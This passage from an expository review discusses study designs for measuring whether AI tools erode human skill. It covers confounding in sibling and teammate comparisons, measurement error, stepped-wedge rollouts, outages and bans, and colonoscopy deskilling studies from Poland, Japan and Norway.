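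A closer comparison can even make this bias worse. Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012), in *Sibling comparison designs*, showed that if siblings resemble each other less in a confound than in their exposure, comparing them always gives a more biased estimate than comparing unrelated people. In a simple linear model where each person's confound influences only their own exposure, the bias changes by this factor:

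(1 − correlation of the confound) ÷ (1 − correlation of exposure)

Suppose that less confident programmers use AI more and would do worse on an unaided test anyway. Suppose also that AI use correlates at 0.6 between teammates, because they have the same tools and deadlines, but confidence correlates at only 0.2. Comparing teammates then multiplies the bias by (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.6), which doubles it. The comparison removes shared reasons for using AI, such as company policy, which did not bias the result, so personal reasons account for more of the remaining differences in use. If the confound were instead something teammates largely share, such as the difficulty of their work, with a correlation of 0.8, the factor would be (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.6) and the comparison would halve the bias.

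Whether to compare teammates or people from different teams depends on which confound seems most worrying. Researchers can also reduce the bias by adjusting for a measured variable related to the confound, as the conference abstract *Co-Twin Control Models* reports for twins. In a workplace, a score from before people had the tool would be an obvious choice, because it probably reflects both confidence and talent.

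With repeated tests, an employer can combine the two designs:

score = person effect + effect of that team in that year + b × AI use + error

The person effect removes stable differences between teammates, and the team effect removes whatever happened to the whole team, such as a new manager. The remaining threat is some other change in one person's circumstances at about the time their AI use changed. A programmer who took on a second project might start using AI to cope, and the extra work could also leave her too tired to do well on the test. The employer could learn nothing about b from teams in which everyone adopted AI on the same day.

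### When colleagues influence one another

*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research* notes that sibling studies usually assume siblings do not significantly influence each other. This is doubtful for siblings who share a bedroom and hardly credible for people who review each other's work. A programmer who never uses AI may still spend half her day reading AI-written code. If AI lowers its users' d′ by 0.3 and this indirect exposure lowers hers by 0.1, comparing her with them will show a loss of only 0.2.

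Spillovers can also exaggerate the loss. Colleagues may bring their difficult cases to the person without AI, and the extra practice would raise her score above what it would have been in a team with no AI. The gap between her and her colleagues would then include her gain as well as their loss. Comparing whole teams that use AI with whole teams that do not would avoid both problems, but it would leave far fewer units to compare.

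An experiment on everyday AI use suggests how such spillovers arise. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. In an office, a colleague asked for help might well use a chatbot to answer.

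Zhao and colleagues did not measure skill, but researchers could adapt their design to do so by testing people without AI before and after the two weeks. They could then see whether those who had abstained recovered some ability. Two weeks may be too short to recover a skill that took years to fade, so a lack of improvement would not mean that no skill had been lost. A much larger improvement than in the one-day group would suggest that resuming practice helps, provided both groups tried equally hard on the test.

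### Unreliable records of AI use

Estimates are also less accurate when researchers don't know how much each person used AI. People forget, guess or give the answer they think their employer wants. The reliability of these figures is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in use. If reliability is 0.8, an ordinary comparison of unrelated people will find 80 percent of the true effect.

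Comparing siblings or teammates makes this worse, because it removes real differences but not errors. Suppose the recorded AI use of two siblings has a correlation of 0.5. Of every 1.0 units of variation, 0.8 are real and 0.2 are error. The siblings share 0.5 of the real variation, which disappears when researchers subtract one record from the other. That leaves 0.3 of real variation and all 0.2 of the error, so the estimate shrinks to

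(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 of the true effect

If AI use lowers d′ by 0.30, comparing unrelated people will show a loss of 0.24, and comparing siblings will show a loss of only 0.18. Researchers usually interpret such a difference as a sign that family background explains part of the association. Here they would attribute a quarter of the association to family background, which explains none of it. The table shows how quickly the problem grows.

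| Reliability of recorded AI use | Share of true effect found among unrelated people | Within pairs, correlation 0.2 | Within pairs, correlation 0.4 | Within pairs, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the bottom right corner, the siblings do not truly differ, so every recorded difference between them is error. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, using simulations where the exposure caused the outcome and family background played no part. With 2,000 sibling pairs, a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, about 90 percent of simulated studies wrongly found statistically significant evidence of family confounding. About 30 percent still did when the significance threshold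 was 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05.

Teams will probably fall towards the right of the table, since people who share tools and deadlines tend to use AI about as much as each other. A study that surveys teammates about their AI use and finds no effect on skill may therefore have had little chance of finding one. Researchers who know the reliability can correct the estimate by dividing it by the shrinkage factor. For example, 0.18 ÷ 0.6 gives back 0.30. But this increases the uncertainty by the same proportion, so a factor close to zero makes the result useless.

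Better records help more than a correction does. In the sibling example, suppose that usage logs raised the reliability from 0.8 to 0.95. The recorded correlation between siblings would also rise, to about 0.59, because less error would obscure their similarity. The comparison would still find 88 percent of the true effect, up from 60 percent.

Researchers can also check whether poor measurement explains a weak result. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* found a weaker association among siblings than in ordinary comparisons, in both Denmark and Sweden. Danish mothers reported their own weight, but Swedish clinics weighed them, so misreporting was unlikely to be the main reason. A study of AI could compare offices that log AI use with offices that rely on surveys. If the effect within teams nearly disappeared only in the offices that used surveys, poor measurement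 would be the likely explanation.

Logs are incomplete too, because they miss what people do on their own phones. Total hours of use are also a poor measure of lost practice. One reviewer might ask AI for a verdict on every case, while a colleague with the same hours of use forms her own opinion first and then uses AI to check it. To estimate the effect of lost practice, an employer would need to record how many cases each person judged before seeing the AI's answer.

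## Tracing a decline to AI

An employer may find that people who use AI do worse without it than they used to, even after ruling out a faulty test and a change in who took it. AI caused this decline if they would have done better had they not been using it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who went without AI. A decline among AI users alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which participants became less accurate on new items each week, measured just after they had used AI. The paper points out that the study had no comparison group without AI. The participants may have grown tired of the task.

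### Other explanations

| Other explanation | How it could distort the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People choose whether to use AI | Those who struggle may use it more | Randomise who gets the tool first |
| Hiring and departures | Strong reviewers leave, or new ones are weaker | Retest the same people, and check the earlier scores of those who left |
| Fewer junior posts | Average experience rises, which can hide a decline | Compare people with equal experience |
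| Workload | Reviewers have more to check and get tired | Keep quotas equal across groups, and hold tests in protected time |
| Harder cases left for humans | AI takes the easy cases, so people's success rate falls | Give everyone the same test cases |
| Ageing | The same staff are several years older | Subtract the change among people of the same age without AI |
| Pandemic schooling | Recent recruits missed teaching | Compare recruits from the same school years with different access to AI |
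| Changed incentives | Employers now reward speed or AI use | Keep pay rules equal across groups, and reward accuracy in the test |

The share of errors a reviewer catches can fall a lot without any loss of skill if her cases get harder. Suppose she catches 80 percent of errors in easy cases and 40 percent in hard ones. When errors are split equally between the two, she catches 60 percent overall. If AI takes over most of the easy work, so that 80 percent of the errors she sees are in hard cases, she catches only 48 percent.

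Ageing could explain a decline among people who left school in the 1990s, and pandemic schooling could explain why this year's recruits do worse than earlier recruits did at the same age, but neither could explain both. If both groups got worse soon after an AI tool arrived, a researcher who doubted that the tool was responsible would need a separate explanation for each group, or another change that affected everybody, such as a change in workload.

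People's choice to use AI is harder to account for. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. The help may have slowed their learning, but people who found the puzzles difficult may also have been more likely to ask.

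The experiment also randomly varied the price of AI help, which offers a way around this problem. Suppose a lower price raised the share of people using AI from 40 to 60 percent and reduced the group's later average by 0.05 items a minute. Dividing 0.05 by the 0.20 increase in the share using AI gives an average loss of 0.25 items a minute among the people whose choice depended on the price. Researchers call this an encouragement design. It assumes that the price affected later performance only by changing who used AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, suggests such designs for studies that link people's AI use to their unaided skill.

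Some of the explanations in the table can themselves be effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and estimated that coding agents increased code submissions by 23 percent. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. If overworked reviewers then miss more errors, AI has weakened oversight without anyone losing skill. An employer deciding whether to adopt agents should count that harm, but a statistical adjustment for workload would remove it.

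The same applies to hiring. Fan cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff after firms adopted agents. Both findings could be right if firms replaced some junior posts with senior ones. A team's average skill might then hold steady even as each member's skill declined.

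Incentives may have changed too. Cawley (2026) reports in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI. Developers with that fear have little reason to try hard at unaided work and some reason to exaggerate how much they use AI.

### A rollout in random order

Gan and Gan propose a trial that would deal with most of these problems. Teams receive an AI checker in random order until all have it, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge rollout. With four groups of teams and a test each year, no group has the checker in the first round, one more gets it before each later round, and all four have it by the fifth. Because the order is random, the groups should differ in age, schooling and talent only by chance. Teams that work closely together should be in the same group to limit spillovers.

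The tests before the rollout show whether the groups started out alike. In every later round, everyone takes a test with the AI off. Comparing teams that have the checker with teams still waiting for it gives the effect of adoption on unaided performance. Researchers must make this comparison within each round because more teams have the checker later in the trial, so other changes over those years could otherwise look like its effect.

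Gan and Gan would also record how much each team practised and how much it relied on the checker. If adopters' scores fell even though they did as much unaided checking as before, loss of practice probably wouldn't be the reason.

Random order alone does not show why performance fell, since a team might get a higher quota along with the checker. Gan and Gan would therefore randomise a training programme separately, to see whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. The results might look like this:

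| Average d′ with the AI off | No extra training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Teams still waiting for the checker | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Teams using the checker | 1.50 | 1.85 |

The checker lowers d′ by 0.30 without training but by only 0.05 with it, so training prevents a loss of 0.25. Among teams that use the checker, d′ is 0.35 higher with training, but 0.10 of that is a benefit that the waiting teams also get. This pattern would support the lost-practice explanation, though training might also restore people's confidence or motivation. If training made no difference, researchers would have to check that people had learned something from it, because, as Gan and Gan note, equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning.

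### Why gradual losses need a different analysis

The usual analysis of a stepped-wedge trial assumes that a treatment has its full effect at once, but skill probably fades over months or years. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the effect changes with length of exposure, the usual estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length, and some of the weights can be negative. The table applies the paper's formula to four groups and five rounds, assuming that half of the variation in teams' average scores reflects lasting differences between teams.

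| Years with the checker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | True average | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 | | |
| Change in d′ if the loss is steady | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Change in d′ if the loss is delayed | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

If the loss is steady, the usual analysis detects less than a third of it. If the loss is delayed, the analysis wrongly shows that the checker improved people's unaided skill. Both errors occur because the analysis partly uses early adopters as a baseline for later ones. The early adopters' skill is still declining, so the later adopters look better by comparison.

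Kenny and colleagues describe models that avoid this error by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure. A trial that adds a training arm still needs these models. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that the usual estimate can also be biased when a trial tests several interventions.

A further difficulty is that the AI product keeps changing. The last group may receive a much more capable checker than the first group, so the effect could depend on the date as well as the length of exposure. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) examines each kind of variation separately, but not both together.

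In the example, only the first group reaches four years of use, and by then no team is still waiting to start. Researchers would have to infer the first group's loss by comparing it with later adopters, assuming that a first year with the new version affects people the same way a first year with the old one did. If one group waited an extra round, researchers could compare the first group with it directly.

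### How many people a trial needs

In the colonoscopy study, the adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. A simple two-arm trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs this many colonoscopies in each arm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a fall of three points instead of six would take about 3,400 colonoscopies per arm.

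The formula treats every colonoscopy as independent, but some doctors find more adenomas than others. Fifty colonoscopies by one doctor therefore say less about doctors in general than one colonoscopy by each of fifty doctors. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (colonoscopies per doctor − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. If it is 0.05 and each doctor performs 50 colonoscopies, the multiplier is 3.45, and each arm needs about 2,800 colonoscopies by 57 doctors. Doubling the number of colonoscopies per doctor reduces the number of doctors needed only to 49, and no further increase would reduce it below about 41.

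Baseline tests help more. If every doctor also performed 50 colonoscopies without AI before the trial, and the real differences between doctors stayed the same, about 27 doctors per arm would be enough. The colonoscopy study had 19 doctors in total, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing teams that adopted at different times

Most employers will not assign AI at random. Researchers can instead extend the earlier comparison between adopters and colleagues who had not yet adopted to whole teams or firms. This method, called difference-in-differences, still assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI.

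Chen and Stratton make this assumption for software firms. They argue that a firm's adoption date depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which plausibly has nothing to do with the firm's growth. The argument is weaker for a study of reviewers' skill, because a firm that is strict about security may both approve AI slowly and train its reviewers better.

Gradual losses are a problem here too. If early adopters lose 0.1 in d′ every year and late adopters lose 0.1 in their first year with the tool, comparing the two groups' changes in that year would suggest that AI had no effect. The comparison group should include only teams that have not yet adopted the tool.

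### Skills that AI leaves alone

Researchers can also compare a skill that AI replaces with a control skill that it does not replace, in the same people. AI should weaken the first skill, whereas ageing or lower effort would probably affect both. The method assumes that the two skills would have followed the same trend without AI, and that AI does not affect the control skill.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, applied this idea to ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. Fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change.

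Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at placement tests. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. The researchers argue that no change in students, curriculum or platform could explain these opposite results.

But the two results could have separate causes. Students who used AI during unsupervised tests would have raised those scores even if no one had learned less. Weaker reading after the pandemic could have lowered supervised scores on word problems more than on graphs. The fall in study time makes AI a more likely cause, but the researchers did not observe AI use directly, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students.

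A company whose AI checker handles only one programming language could compare its reviewers' skill in that language with their skill in another. But the comparison would understate the harm if reliance on the checker made them less careful in both languages. Control skills also go out of date once AI can perform them. Rismanchian and colleagues expect the line between problems AI can and can't handle to move as AI gets better at reading images and operating a browser.

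### More use, more loss

If AI erodes skill, people who hand over more of their work to it should lose more skill. Such a dose-response pattern is evidence of cause only if heavy and light users are otherwise alike, and if the loss of skill did not lead people to use AI. Someone whose skill is fading because of illness or age might well turn to AI for help. Test scores from before people had AI would help show whether the decline came first.

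These studies also have to be large. Fan used public data on 181 students to try to compare groups with different patterns of AI use, but found the sample too small to detect any plausible effect. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which requires thousands of participants.

### Outages and bans

An outage takes AI away from people who did not choose to stop using it. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled a registry of outages, including 709 that lasted between one hour and a day and could have affected software developers. Wu compared these with the release of new automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing such a program fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, then rebounded on the third day after the outage.

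This shows that developers depend on AI, but not that they have lost skill, because skill does not disappear and return within days. Many may have just waited for the service to come back. To study lost skill, researchers could compare how well long-standing and recent users work during the same outage. They would have to assume that the two groups do equally difficult work and are equally able to switch to another AI service. Wu could not see whether anyone had switched. Gan and Gan add that a system change or an unusually difficult task might cause both an outage and poor performance.

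Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even during outages. They had apparently learned from the assistant, though their pace alone does not show whether they would notice a wrong answer.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers there with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output. Experienced programmers showed no overall change but did slightly less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025) covered a longer period and found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. It also estimated that programmers learned 8.4 percent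 fewer new programming languages, its measure of new skills, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

Neither study provides much evidence about lost skill. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when Italy banned it, so programmers had little time to forget anything, and starting to use a new programming language with a chatbot's help does not show that someone can write it alone. A ban is also a good natural experiment only if people obey it and nothing else changes in the country at the same time. Some Italians got around the ban, and GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, remained available.

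Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers who went without language models for four days. Such a short break can show where people depend on AI, but not whether they were more capable before they started using it.

### Fewer people willing to work without AI

All of these designs become harder to carry out as AI use spreads. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while studying how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first study, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 19 percent slower. For a second study that began in August 2025, 57 developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

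In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust the new results. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for returning developers and 4 percent less for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The researchers think the true gains were probably larger.

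Refusals could also bias a study of skill. Suppose 60 percent of developers have lost 0.1 in d′ and the other 40 percent, who rely on AI most, have lost 0.5. The average loss is 0.26. If three-quarters of the heavy users refuse to take part, the measured average loss will be only 0.16. Higher pay might persuade some of them to participate, but could be expensive. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that many developers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10 percent raise.

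People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. In the online experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an estimated 13 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it, and some participants with access to AI did not. The difference in use between the groups was therefore about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a trial needs about twice as many participants to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring what people actually use, for example with activity logs or screen recordings.

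A stepped-wedge rollout promises every group access eventually, which makes waiting more acceptable. In a trial described in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors in the control group agreed to postpone their AI projects for at least one term, and all of them adopted AI in the next term they taught. A one-term comparison may be long enough to study learning in a course but too short to detect skill loss in experienced professionals, which may happen much more slowly.

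Becker and colleagues are considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding back work they want to do with AI, and would suit an unaided skill test. Shorter experiments would not help measure deskilling, because the control group has to keep practising without AI for as long as skill takes to fade.

If nobody will give up AI for that long, researchers could randomly assign some users to work without it one day a week. This would show whether extra practice improves their unaided skill, but not how much skill they had already lost.

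### Recovering a baseline from old records

Many organisations did not test their staff before AI arrived, but old records can partly make up for this. Rismanchian and colleagues could look back to 2015 because ALEKS had kept its logs. Professional bodies may still have old certification exams and each candidate's answers. They could give the same questions to new candidates under supervision, after checking for outdated ones.

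Software companies often have records of past code reviews. Independent experts could recheck a random sample of changes reviewed in 2021 and count missed faults and false alarms. Counting only faults that surfaced later would make the original reviewers seem better than they were, because some missed faults may never have surfaced. Current reviewers who had not seen the changes before could then check them with AI off. They would know less about the project than the original reviewers did, so the company should also give both groups some unfamiliar code, if the original reviewers still work there and have used little AI.

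Archives cannot show how well people in 2021 would have caught the mistakes today's AI makes, because those mistakes did not yet exist. But organisations that already use AI can still measure their staff's skill before adopting the next tool. A company whose programmers use chatbots but not yet agents could test them now and repeat the test after they start using agents. The first test would provide a baseline for measuring how agents affect the programmers' skill, but not how chatbots have already affected it.

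## Evidence from professionals at work

Colonoscopy has produced more direct evidence about lost skill than any other kind of work that uses AI. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and searches for growths while withdrawing it. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Clinics can switch the software off, and many already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

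The adenoma detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, which nobody knows, as well as on how many of those the doctor finds. If a clinic starts to see healthier patients, its rate falls even though its doctors search as well as ever. A test of skill with seeded errors avoids this problem because the testers know how many errors there are to find.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

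*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) started the current debate. It examined four Polish centres that introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

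The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI during two periods, about three months before the software arrived and about three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

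The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, with the AI off. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Applied to the starting rate of 28.4 percent, that ratio gives about 21.5 percent, so the adjustment hardly changed the result.

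The fall was very uneven. The paper gives the starting rates and overall totals for each centre, from which the later rates follow.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, with it off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The two centres with the highest starting rates lost the most, which Budzyń and colleagues say could reflect regression to the mean. The fall was even more uneven between doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI should harm women's skills more than men's, so something particular to those five doctors or their patients seems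 a likelier explanation.

Four centres is also a very small sample. If each centre counts as one observation, the average change is −6.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. This suggests a decline, but with so few observations it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 percent of younger ones. For age alone to explain the six-point fall in the detection rate, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. The median ages imply a drop of at most ten points in that share, which would explain about two points of the fall in detection. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent, which should have raised the detection rate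 slightly, since men have more adenomas.

The recorded differences therefore explain little, but the unrecorded ones are more worrying. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35 percent of patients before and 40 percent after, and no adjustment can correct for unrecorded reasons. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers differences between the patient groups a major concern. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

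Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, only weeks after the centres introduced AI, and this could have changed the mix of patients. Once the first 100 procedures at each centre are left out, most of the "after" period must fall within the suspension. The centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the data rose from 795 to 1,382 (648 without AI and 734 with it). These additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had treated sooner, or more likely if they included people who had missed screening.

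Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. This is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. Doctors who had stopped doing screening colonoscopies had time for more diagnostic ones, so their total workload may have risen much less than the count did.

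The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, which would have shown how much the suspension, or the change from autumn to winter, affected detection. Its results from days when the AI was on count against the idea that only unaided skill suffered. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before they had the AI. A randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that this device raises detection by about 20 percent in relative terms, so with the original patients and level of skill, the rate should have been about 34 percent. Detection was about a quarter below that expected rate with the AI on and about a fifth below the earlier rate with it off. A change in the patients would produce a shortfall on both kinds of day. So would doctors searching less carefully all the time, but the software should have made up for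 some of that.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials were doing worse than usual when the AI was off. In their own study, someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Zhou replies that the claim about earlier trials is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors working without AI had been exposed to it.

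The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But a drop of a fifth, like the one in the overall rate, would have been only about 0.013, well within the margin of error of 0.03 in either direction. The count among patients with at least one adenoma is slightly more informative. Doctors who overlook more growths should usually find fewer in patients who have several, but the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. That fits a change in patients a little better than a loss of skill, although the uncertainty is again too large to rule out a real drop.

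### Three months is a short time to lose a skill

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, it is doubtful that the doctors lost skill through lack of practice, because they kept doing colonoscopies without AI. They did at least 648 diagnostic ones in the later period, about a fifth fewer than before. They had also lost their screening work, but people with nearly three decades of experience would not normally forget how to find polyps in one winter while still doing unaided colonoscopies on many of their working days.

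Budzyń and colleagues make a similar argument when they dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills had drifted for other reasons. They say that experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over such a short period, but that counts equally against deskilling. As a mechanism, they propose that reliance on AI makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, which describes effort and attention more than ability. Osmani likewise asks whether the doctors had simply changed their habits. Skill reallocation, which van de Sande and colleagues proposed as an explanation, would also be a change of habit at first.

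The distinction affects the remedy, but the harm to patients whose adenomas were missed is the same either way. A habit of waiting for the software's box to appear could harm patients on the first day the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues urge caution because their study was observational, and they call for prospective research such as randomised crossover trials. That seems right given how uncertain the result is.

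### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found no decline. It followed a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

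The researchers used propensity-score matching to pair patients who were equally likely, based on their recorded characteristics, to end up in a room with AI. This left 4,712 patients, half in each kind of room. They then tracked each doctor's results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when the doctor does better than a target and falls when the doctor does worse. In a simple version with a target of 25 percent, each colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without such a finding subtracts 0.25. The total stays level over time for a doctor with a detection rate of 25 percent and rises by about 5 points per 100 procedures for one with a rate of 30 percent.

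The "high detectors", doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 percent before the AI was introduced, continued to improve in the rooms without it. The "low detectors", who had started below 25 percent, improved when they used AI but showed no significant change without it. Their gains with AI did not carry over to their unaided work, but that work did not get measurably worse either.

Regression to the mean should have raised the low detectors' later results, so the lack of change could hide a small decline. It should also have lowered the high detectors' results slightly, which strengthens the finding that they improved.

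*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team. The editorial also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

A more serious limit is that the analysis followed doctors' unaided results only after the AI arrived. If their detection had dropped in the first few weeks and then stayed level, the analysis could easily miss the drop, which a before-and-after comparison would find. Matching does not help, because it makes patients in the two kinds of room alike but not patients in 2021 and 2023.

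Henry and East (2026) also object, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more large adenomas and more cancers. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

Okumura's team reports in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors found 79 adenomas with high-grade changes without AI and 72 with it, a negligible difference between groups of equal size. The published percentages, 4.6 and 3.0, differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and doctors using AI found many more small ones. The difference in invasive cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. The team attributes it to unmeasured differences between patients, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and doctors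 would be unlikely to need help to see them. That may well be right, but if matching left one group with nearly twice as many cancers, it may have left other differences too.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial so far. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

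The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory result, though it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
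| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent came almost entirely from a change in the share of colonoscopies each doctor did, so it is little evidence of lasting improvement. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's overall rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8 percent. The odds ratio is so close to 1 because it accounts for who did each procedure.

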